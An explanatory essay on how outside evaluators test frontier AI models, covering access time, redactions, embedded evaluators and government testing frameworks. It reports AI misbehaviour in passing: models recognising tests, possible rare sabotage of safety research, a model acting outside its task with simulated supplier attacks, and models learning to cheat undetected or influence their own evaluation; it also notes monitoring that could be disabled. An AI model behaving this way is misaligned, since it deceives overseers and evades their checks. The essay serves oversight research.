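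Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard it can be to balance publication against security. The company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents did not cover all of their activity, and there were simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a good reason, since a future model could learn from the text how to escape monitoring. But readers of the redacted version cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are and have to rely on someone who has seen the full report.

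### Comments on drafts

Exchanging drafts can improve both documents, but, like a readiness review, it removes faults from the final record. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

METR's second review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report drops two significant issues and six minor ones but keeps a record of them in an appendix. There were also two reviews of the section on automated research. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original because it shows how well Anthropic reasons without outside help, which is useful for judging reports that nobody reviews.

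A developer's private explanation can also lead an evaluator to drop a criticism without any change to the public text. METR withdrew some objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic sent it more information. In one case, Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, and METR dropped its complaint that the cause was unclear. METR marked such cases as resolved by private correspondence, so readers at least know that an explanation exists.

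The exchange did not always favour Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the result but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

A right to approve publication gives the developer more power than a right to comment. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews altogether. Its check of the Opus 4.6 review led METR to reword one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training, and its check of the research review led to no redactions. However, even an unused veto can affect a review, because an evaluator may soften a sentence in advance. A veto also biases the public record, since any vetoed review would be missing from it. METR was allowed to tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the reports,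 so outsiders would at least have noticed if a review never appeared.

### The developers' case for negotiating

Developers have good reasons to want a say in these terms. Deep access creates security risks, because a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help someone plan an attack, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how between them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that evaluators should receive only the information they need and show that they can protect it.

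Another argument is that tests should be relevant, because a badly designed one wastes everyone's time and can overstate or understate the danger. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, because users are likely to work with the model that way, and advises them on how to get the model's best performance. It also argues that a test of safeguards should match a realistic attacker. Testers with an unlimited budget may break a safeguard that would stop nearly everyone, and their report could then exaggerate the danger.

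Developers can also correct factual errors, since they know their systems better than an outside evaluator does. For example, an evaluator might mistake a fault in its own software for a weakness in the model.

METR says it is very reasonable for developers to check a report for sensitive information, and that developers can share more technical detail when they know it will be kept confidential. To make sharing safer, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access through an API, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the developer's premises.

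The remaining disagreement is about how much control the developer should have. To protect a secret, a developer needs the right to remove it from a report, but not the right to block the report's conclusions. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR afterwards told readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. METR wants future agreements with Anthropic to limit pre-publication review to redactions. Similarly, a developer can advise on how to run a model without deciding which risks the evaluator may study, and can correct facts without approving the evaluator's judgement of them.

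Brundage and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary or redacted version of the audit report and give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone other than the company's managers would then know what the public version left out. Boards and similar bodies could also request reviews themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect part of the company's board, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* urged it to use that power next time.

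## How early and for how long evaluators can test before release

The developer also decides when an outside evaluation starts and how long it lasts. The developer can test a new model for months, while an evaluator often gets about a week. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested versions of that model throughout its training, including several without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to do its testing.

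The length of access limits what an evaluator can find, and the start date determines whether the developer has time to act on the findings. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on 13 November 2025. Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November, which left about one working day to respond to anything the institute found at the end. A company can add a filter or a warning in that time, but it can hardly retrain a model and test it again.

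### Documented access periods

Developers and evaluators publish the length of access for only some models. The periods below come from system cards and evaluators' reports. Most of those before 2026 are quoted in the list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The last column is a rough conversion.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Published period | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
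| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unclear |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI red team | "Several weeks" | Unclear |
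| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | One-week window | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
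| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

For o3, the 15 days in OpenAI's system card and the three weeks in METR's report agree if OpenAI counted working days. Microsoft's work on GPT-5 was not fully independent, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive Beth Barnes says that OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, and that this helped METR evaluate the model more meaningfully than past ones.

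The access periods in the table may not be typical, because the table leaves out every model whose period is unpublished. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR listed what OpenAI had provided but not how long the testing took. The periods also show no steady trend. The shortest is from 2026, but later that year METR had twice as long with Anthropic's models as it had with GPT-4.5.

Developers have sometimes involved outsiders much earlier, while the model was still changing. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and outside testers tried versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. How long each tester had access is unknown.

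### Claude Opus 4.6 and the assessment Apollo did not give

Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Even if Apollo could use the second checkpoint until the day before the release, it had only eight working days to test it. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than these dates would allow.

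Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

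By declining to give an assessment, Apollo told readers more accurately how little its tests had shown than if it had written only that it had found no egregious misalignment. That statement would have been true, but many readers would have taken it as a pass, even though a model that recognises a test can pass it without being aligned.

A longer test with the same scenarios would have made the model just as suspicious, but more time might have allowed Apollo to build more convincing ones. Apollo learned that it needed them only after testing had started.

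After its three working days, the UK institute reported that it had looked for attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model rarely said openly that it was being tested, but when the institute asked it about a single interaction that was a test, it recognised this 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

The institute warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The institute had also tested only a limited number of scenarios.

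Anthropic's staff were also under time pressure when they used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though the company does not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Outside evaluators often rely on a developer's internal results, so a rushed internal schedule can weaken their evidence too.

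### What more runs can detect

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, p is 0.001. The middle column below gives the chance of seeing it at least once. The last column gives the highest rate of misbehaviour still plausible, with 95% confidence, if the evaluator sees none.

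| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour | Highest plausible rate after no sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

An evaluator who sees no incidents in 500 runs can rule out an incident rate of 1%, but not 0.5%. If people gave the model a million tasks a day after release, a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 incidents a day.

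How many days these runs take depends on the task. A long programming or hacking task might keep a model busy for two hours. If the developer allows ten runs at once, the evaluator can finish 120 a day, so 500 runs take just over four days and 3,000 take 25. If the runs simply repeat the same task, the developer could shorten this a lot by providing enough computing power for 100 at once.

Computing power helps less if the behaviour appears only in certain situations. Suppose a model deletes its logs in only one kind of situation, which makes up 1% of all situations, and does so in 10% of runs there. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. An evaluator who runs 50 different scenarios 60 times each, for a total of 3,000 runs, has only a 39% chance of seeing the deletion, because there is a good chance that none of the 50 scenarios is of the right kind. Spreading the same 3,000 runs over 300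 scenarios raises the chance to 86%, but writing and checking the extra 250 scenarios takes staff time.

Developers miss rare failures too. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 100,000 queries based on some 750 starting instructions, and the company says an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. Even if the queries were all independent, a failure that happens once in a million queries would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the audit.

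Short tests can still catch common behaviour. A few dozen runs would probably reveal something that happens in, say, one case in ten. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the limits of the task were explicit. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded it to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

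### Tests that fit into a few days

An evaluator with a week has to rely mostly on tests that already exist. Designing a new test involves writing the tasks, checking that they can be solved, deciding how to score them and trying them on older models for comparison. An evaluator that runs the same tests on each new model avoids most of this work, but the developer can then predict what the next test will contain.

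The access periods in the table show why an evaluator would have trouble replacing a familiar test at short notice, but they don't show that any developer trained a model for a test it expected.

Studies with human participants are especially hard to fit into a short period. In one of Anthropic's biology trials of Opus 4.6, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded the plans. The participants' work alone could have taken up the UK institute's three days, leaving no time for grading.

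These slow studies are becoming more important. Anthropic relied mainly on human trials and expert testers to judge whether Opus 4.6 had reached the company's next threshold for biological risk, because the model scored too well on most of the automated tests to rule that out. An evaluator with only a few days could run only the automated tests, which are the least useful for this decision.

Careful checking also takes time. METR reviewed failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven faulty tasks, some of which required tools that the model did not have. Excluding those tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The increase did not change METR's conclusion, but an evaluator who skipped this check could not have known that.

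Evaluators can do some of the work before access begins. With two months' notice of a new model, for example, they can write new scenarios and test them on an older model. This would make their tests harder for the developer to predict, and it would not delay the release. But Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 shows that a new model can make a prepared test unsuitable in unexpected ways.

### Twenty business days and the age of the tested version

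The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls a testing period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A 2025 evaluation standard called AEF-1 says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems. None of the periods in the table with a clear length is that long. METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, and the UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6.

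The code's wording allows exceptions. Three days may be enough to repeat an automated test on a slightly changed model, but are much less likely to be enough for a first test of whether a new model hides its intentions.

Developers can reasonably object that a longer period means testing an older version. If an evaluator needs four weeks and the developer needs another week to respond, testing has to begin five weeks before the release. The developer may still be training the model then and could stop and wait, but the delay would cost money and give competitors time to catch up.

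METR's trend figures give a rough idea of how much a month matters for one kind of skill. METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two estimates of the trend, in which the time horizon of leading models doubles every seven months or every four. At those rates, the time horizon grows by about 10% or 17% in four weeks. METR's margin of error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the error from testing a month-old version would usually be small by comparison. However, these trends describe successive models, and a single model could improve much faster in its last weeks of training.

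The objection is stronger for refusals and filters, which developers can change quickly and late in the process. Transformer reported that the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Two or three days of testing the final filter might have solved this, while a month with an earlier version would not have.

Evaluators can combine a long test of an early version with a short test of the final one. They could measure dangerous skills and develop new scenarios on the early checkpoint, then repeat the most important tests on the release version. The UK institute did something similar with Opus 4.6. It did its main testing on an early snapshot and later found that its conclusions also seemed to apply to the final model. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

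In its own testing, Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas of risk, so it included the scores of every snapshot in its assessment of the model's capabilities. An evaluator who does the same is less likely to underestimate the final model because of one unusually weak snapshot.

METR made its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less dependent on the exact version tested by estimating what later models might do. In its pessimistic forecast, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. That margin leaves room for a few more weeks of training. But the forecast assumed no sudden breakthrough, and a test of the final model might help to reveal one.

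### The US government's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking skills are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

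A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The American and European figures are similar in length, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one is a minimum. A developer that gave the government five days would still be within the American limit. However, the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which could be some time before the public does, so government testers might start more than 30 days before public release.

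Thirty days would still be a large increase. The US centre that tests models for the Commerce Department had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It spent at least two or three days of the Opus 4.5 week trying to get dangerous help from the model.

Officials completed the detailed framework by its August deadline. The government invites companies to take part but does not compel them, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders therefore know the 30-day limit from the order, but not how much notice developers get, whether there is a minimum period, or what happens if the testers need longer.

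In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about the framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

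Secrecy normally protects a test by keeping its contents from the developer being tested. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large developers have read the framework while the public has not, and that the government largely left out open-source developers. Outsiders cannot tell how much those companies know. Their advantage is small if they know only the procedure, but if they also know which skills the tests measure and where the threshold lies, they could prepare a model to stay just below it.

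The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently, and accepts that this would take extra time. Unless the centres worked alongside the agencies, their assessments would use up part of the 30 days.

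### Whether American or British testers go first

In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Officials also argued that the US should go first "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

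Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called it the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The first seems to have come before the White House's request became public, so the request may not explain both refusals.

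Testing one after the other leaves less time for whoever goes second. If a developer has a testable version 40 days before release and the US government uses its full 30 days, the UK institute has ten days left, including weekends. If the US review runs late, the institute may get no time before the release. Both governments could have 40 days if they tested at the same time, though the developer would have to support two teams of evaluators.

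Parallel testing is also useful because the two governments test for different things. The new American framework covers hacking, while the British institute's tests of Opus 4.6 concerned sabotage of safety research. Even a longer and more thorough American review would therefore not replace the British one.

The US government reversed its request in October, so developers may again give the British institute models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Telegraph. The institute's access changed twice in less than three weeks, for reasons unrelated to any model's risks. Such changes make it difficult for an evaluator to plan tests that take a month to prepare.

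## Access and timing rules that limit the effect of preparation

A developer can get round any single access or timing rule. In a surprise audit, the evaluator may still receive an unrepresentative model, and an evaluator who receives the right model may have too little time to test it. The table compares nine rules that would make misleading preparation harder, or at least let readers see its effect.

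| Rule | What it mainly limits | Main cost | How a developer could still adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing access instead of dated visits | Temporary improvement and concealment | Security risks and staff time | Keep sensitive matters outside the agreed access |
| Randomly timed checks | Temporary improvement | Disruption | Alter records, or react as soon as a check starts |
| A committed model version with a log of changes | Selection | Record keeping | Pick a convenient version before committing |
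| Retesting after release | Selection and temporary improvement | Repeated testing | Recognise the evaluator's account |
| Private tests | Training for the test | Outsiders cannot check the questions | Infer the questions from earlier rounds |
| A minimum testing period | Rushed testing | Delay, or an older version | Limit the number of requests |
| A right to widen the scope | Selection of topics | An unpredictable workload | Answer new requests slowly |
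| Disclosure of readiness findings | Repairs that hide how often faults arise | Less reason to look for faults | Write fewer faults down |
| Published terms | Selection of topics, and readers' ignorance of it | Some loss of confidentiality | Rely on informal understandings |

### When the evaluator looks

Giving evaluators continuing access can turn a temporary improvement into a lasting one. Suppose a developer assigns five extra people to watch for misuse while an evaluator is present. For a ten-day visit, this takes 50 working days of staff time. If the evaluator stays all year, it takes about 1,250, and users get the better monitoring all year. Continuing access also requires the developer to vet the evaluators, protect its secrets and answer their questions. The developer could still hold sensitive conversations by phone or keep a project in a system the evaluators can't see.

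Random checks require evaluators to be present less often. They suit anything that leaves a daily record, such as the monitoring of internal AI agents, because the evaluator can choose the dates afterwards. If a developer had left its monitoring partly switched off on 36 of the past 180 days, an evaluator who examined ten of the 180 days at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 36. The developer can no longer change what happened on those days, but it could edit the logs, so they need protection against tampering. For checks on present conditions, even an hour's warning may be too much, as in the case of the Las Vegas restaurants.

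A minimum testing period, such as the EU code's 20 business days, does little to limit selection. A developer could also comply with it while allowing only a few hundred requests a day. A rule that set a minimum number of requests and counted only days when access worked would be harder to evade.

Extra days help only if the evaluator has useful tests to run. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 through an API, but it would have needed more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

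Retesting after release can show whether a developer has relaxed its safeguards or released a different model. AISI lists several reasons to retest, including major updates, new tools such as web search, and outside discoveries that help users get around safeguards. Evaluators can do some of this retesting through ordinary customer accounts. But it cannot prevent harm that a model does inside the company before release, and it does not cover models that the company never releases.

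### What the evaluator tests

When a developer commits to one version of a system for evaluation, everyone can compare other versions with it. Hashes and secure hardware can help confirm which model ran, but the evaluator also needs a dated log of changes to the system prompt, filters and tools. If the log shows that the developer changed a filter in March, the evaluator can repeat the filter tests without redoing a month of biology testing. The developer could still commit to whichever of ten versions suits it best, so the parties should agree on a rule for choosing the version, and do so before anyone sees the scores.

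Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when any condition no longer holds. They suggest occasional deep reviews for slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for what changes daily. An evaluator's finding that a filter blocks certain attacks might then expire when the developer changes the filter, while a finding about the board's powers could last for a year.

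Keeping test questions private limits how much developers can train for the test. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies hand their internal tests to an outside organisation, which would run them and share only the results. Each company would know the tests it had contributed, so the organisation should report that company's scores on those tests separately. The post cites Euro NCAP as a precedent, a voluntary scheme that has crash-tested cars since 1997 with manufacturers' active support. Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures, so it is a better precedent for independent testing than for secret tests.

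An evaluator who has the right to widen an audit's scope can follow up on unexpected behavior, such as a model deleting its own logs. This right makes the work less predictable for both sides, and a developer could take weeks to answer a request that the original agreement did not mention. Developers would gain less from delay if they had to answer by a deadline and the evaluator could publish a list of refused requests.

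### What readers learn about the preparation

Requiring developers to disclose the faults they find while preparing for an audit would preserve evidence that repairs remove, but it could penalize the wrong companies. Suppose one developer searches thoroughly, finds twelve faults and repairs them all, while another barely looks and finds two. If both had to publish the number of faults, the more careful company would look worse. A better rule would have developers give the evaluator the full list and describe how hard they searched, then let the evaluator report what it concludes from them. Companies could still avoid writing faults down, so evaluators should also compare the list with internal messages and incident records.

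Publishing the terms of an evaluation lets readers judge how much the developer's preparation could matter, though it does not prevent that preparation. A reader who knows that the developer chose the checkpoint, set the date and excluded cybersecurity will not assume that a clean result covers the whole product. Publication has little downside, because the parties can publish most terms without revealing anything about the model. They should also publish informal understandings, which can matter as much as the written contract.

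### Anthropic's terms with METR

Continuing access has become the most prominent of these ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic announced in October that METR had started this work. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

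According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace and can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

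This is a large change from the terms of the misalignment review that METR published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic and colleagues based that review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it.

A much deeper study followed on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

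METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An outsider with ten days of API access could not have collected most of the evidence behind that estimate.

The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic said the speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close it was to 2, so a reader could easily have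 assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

That detail mattered for Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers still cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

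The table makes it harder for Anthropic to conceal that something is missing, but it cannot replace the missing evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as trusting that it copied the evidence correctly, which is all a single clear measurement would have required.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

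OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and access to researchers. Apollo will publish two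 reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that one training exercise rewarded a model for hiding its errors, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, perhaps from the training records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

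This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. Good records therefore matter more to Apollo, and a developer with something to hide could benefit from keeping poor ones.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will have access to checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI knows which run METR will examine, but it cannot change what the model has already done there. That makes advance notice much less useful than it would be for a test of a model still in training.

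Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could improve OpenAI's models, but it deserves less weight than an independent audit.

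The terms of access can undo some of the benefit of embedding evaluators inside a company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks but would also learn what the evaluators were about to examine, which would bring back the advance notice that continuing access was supposed to remove. Staff might also speak less frankly with an observer present.

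### The evaluators' own conditions

In an open letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out minimum conditions for such arrangements. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for:

- evaluators that developers do not own or govern, with no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings;
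- several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with direct communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- access equal to that of senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

The letter accepts redactions, but only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It is debatable whether Anthropic's redactions in November met this condition. Information that would speed up a competitor may well be valuable intellectual property, but it is also likely to be central evidence in a study of how much AI is speeding up research.

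Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because testing a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. One of its examples involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also argues that a misaligned model might interfere with its successor before an outside evaluator had seen either, and that some risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

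Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including reward signals, intermediate checkpoints and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model cheats in a tenth of its training tasks, and the developer then trains it until the monitors find no more cheating. The final checkpoint would look the same whether the model had stopped cheating or learned to cheat undetected. The training records could help an evaluator tell which was more likely.

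An embedded evaluator might also leak more information and be influenced by more people. Apollo Research's general norms are to share sensitive information with as few people as practical and to bar staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. Large American banks have government examiners who work with them all year, often in the banks' offices. Like METR's staff, the examiners can read internal documents and talk to employees without waiting for an annual visit.

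A bank cannot refuse examiners or send them away, and banking law lets supervisors demand records, order changes and impose fines. By contrast, Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

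Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public rarely learns of a problem until the regulator takes formal action. METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything, but it can tell the public that the company may have crossed a warning threshold. That could influence customers, investors and legislators if they understand the finding and care about it.

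Experience in banking also suggests that examiners who stay with an institution can become too deferential to it. After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed. One employee told him they had seen this closeness to the banks develop within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people with the expertise and confidence to challenge banks, and encouraging them to do so.

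Examiners can also notice a problem but not act forcefully enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. A supervisor's policies can also make criticism harder. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that had raised the threshold for criticising banks.

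METR's team could face similar pressures. Its members work in Anthropic's offices, depend on its staff for explanations, and may hope to be invited back. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. So far, METR's published work does not suggest that it has become too deferential. In November it disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and described the extent of the redactions at the top of its report. But the arrangement is new, and Beim's report concerned habits that had become part of an institution.

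American bank regulators limit this problem by rotating lead examiners and making some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could adopt both rules, although few people have the necessary skills. A ban on working at two AI companies at once might protect trade secrets but make the problem worse, because an evaluator who sees only one company may come to think that its practices are normal.

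### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. If most evaluators insist on the same minimum, a developer has less opportunity to choose one that demands less. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and the Forum says that embedded evaluation will need much more work on standards and enforcement.

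In a paper published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. An AAL-1 audit covers a particular system over a limited period and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

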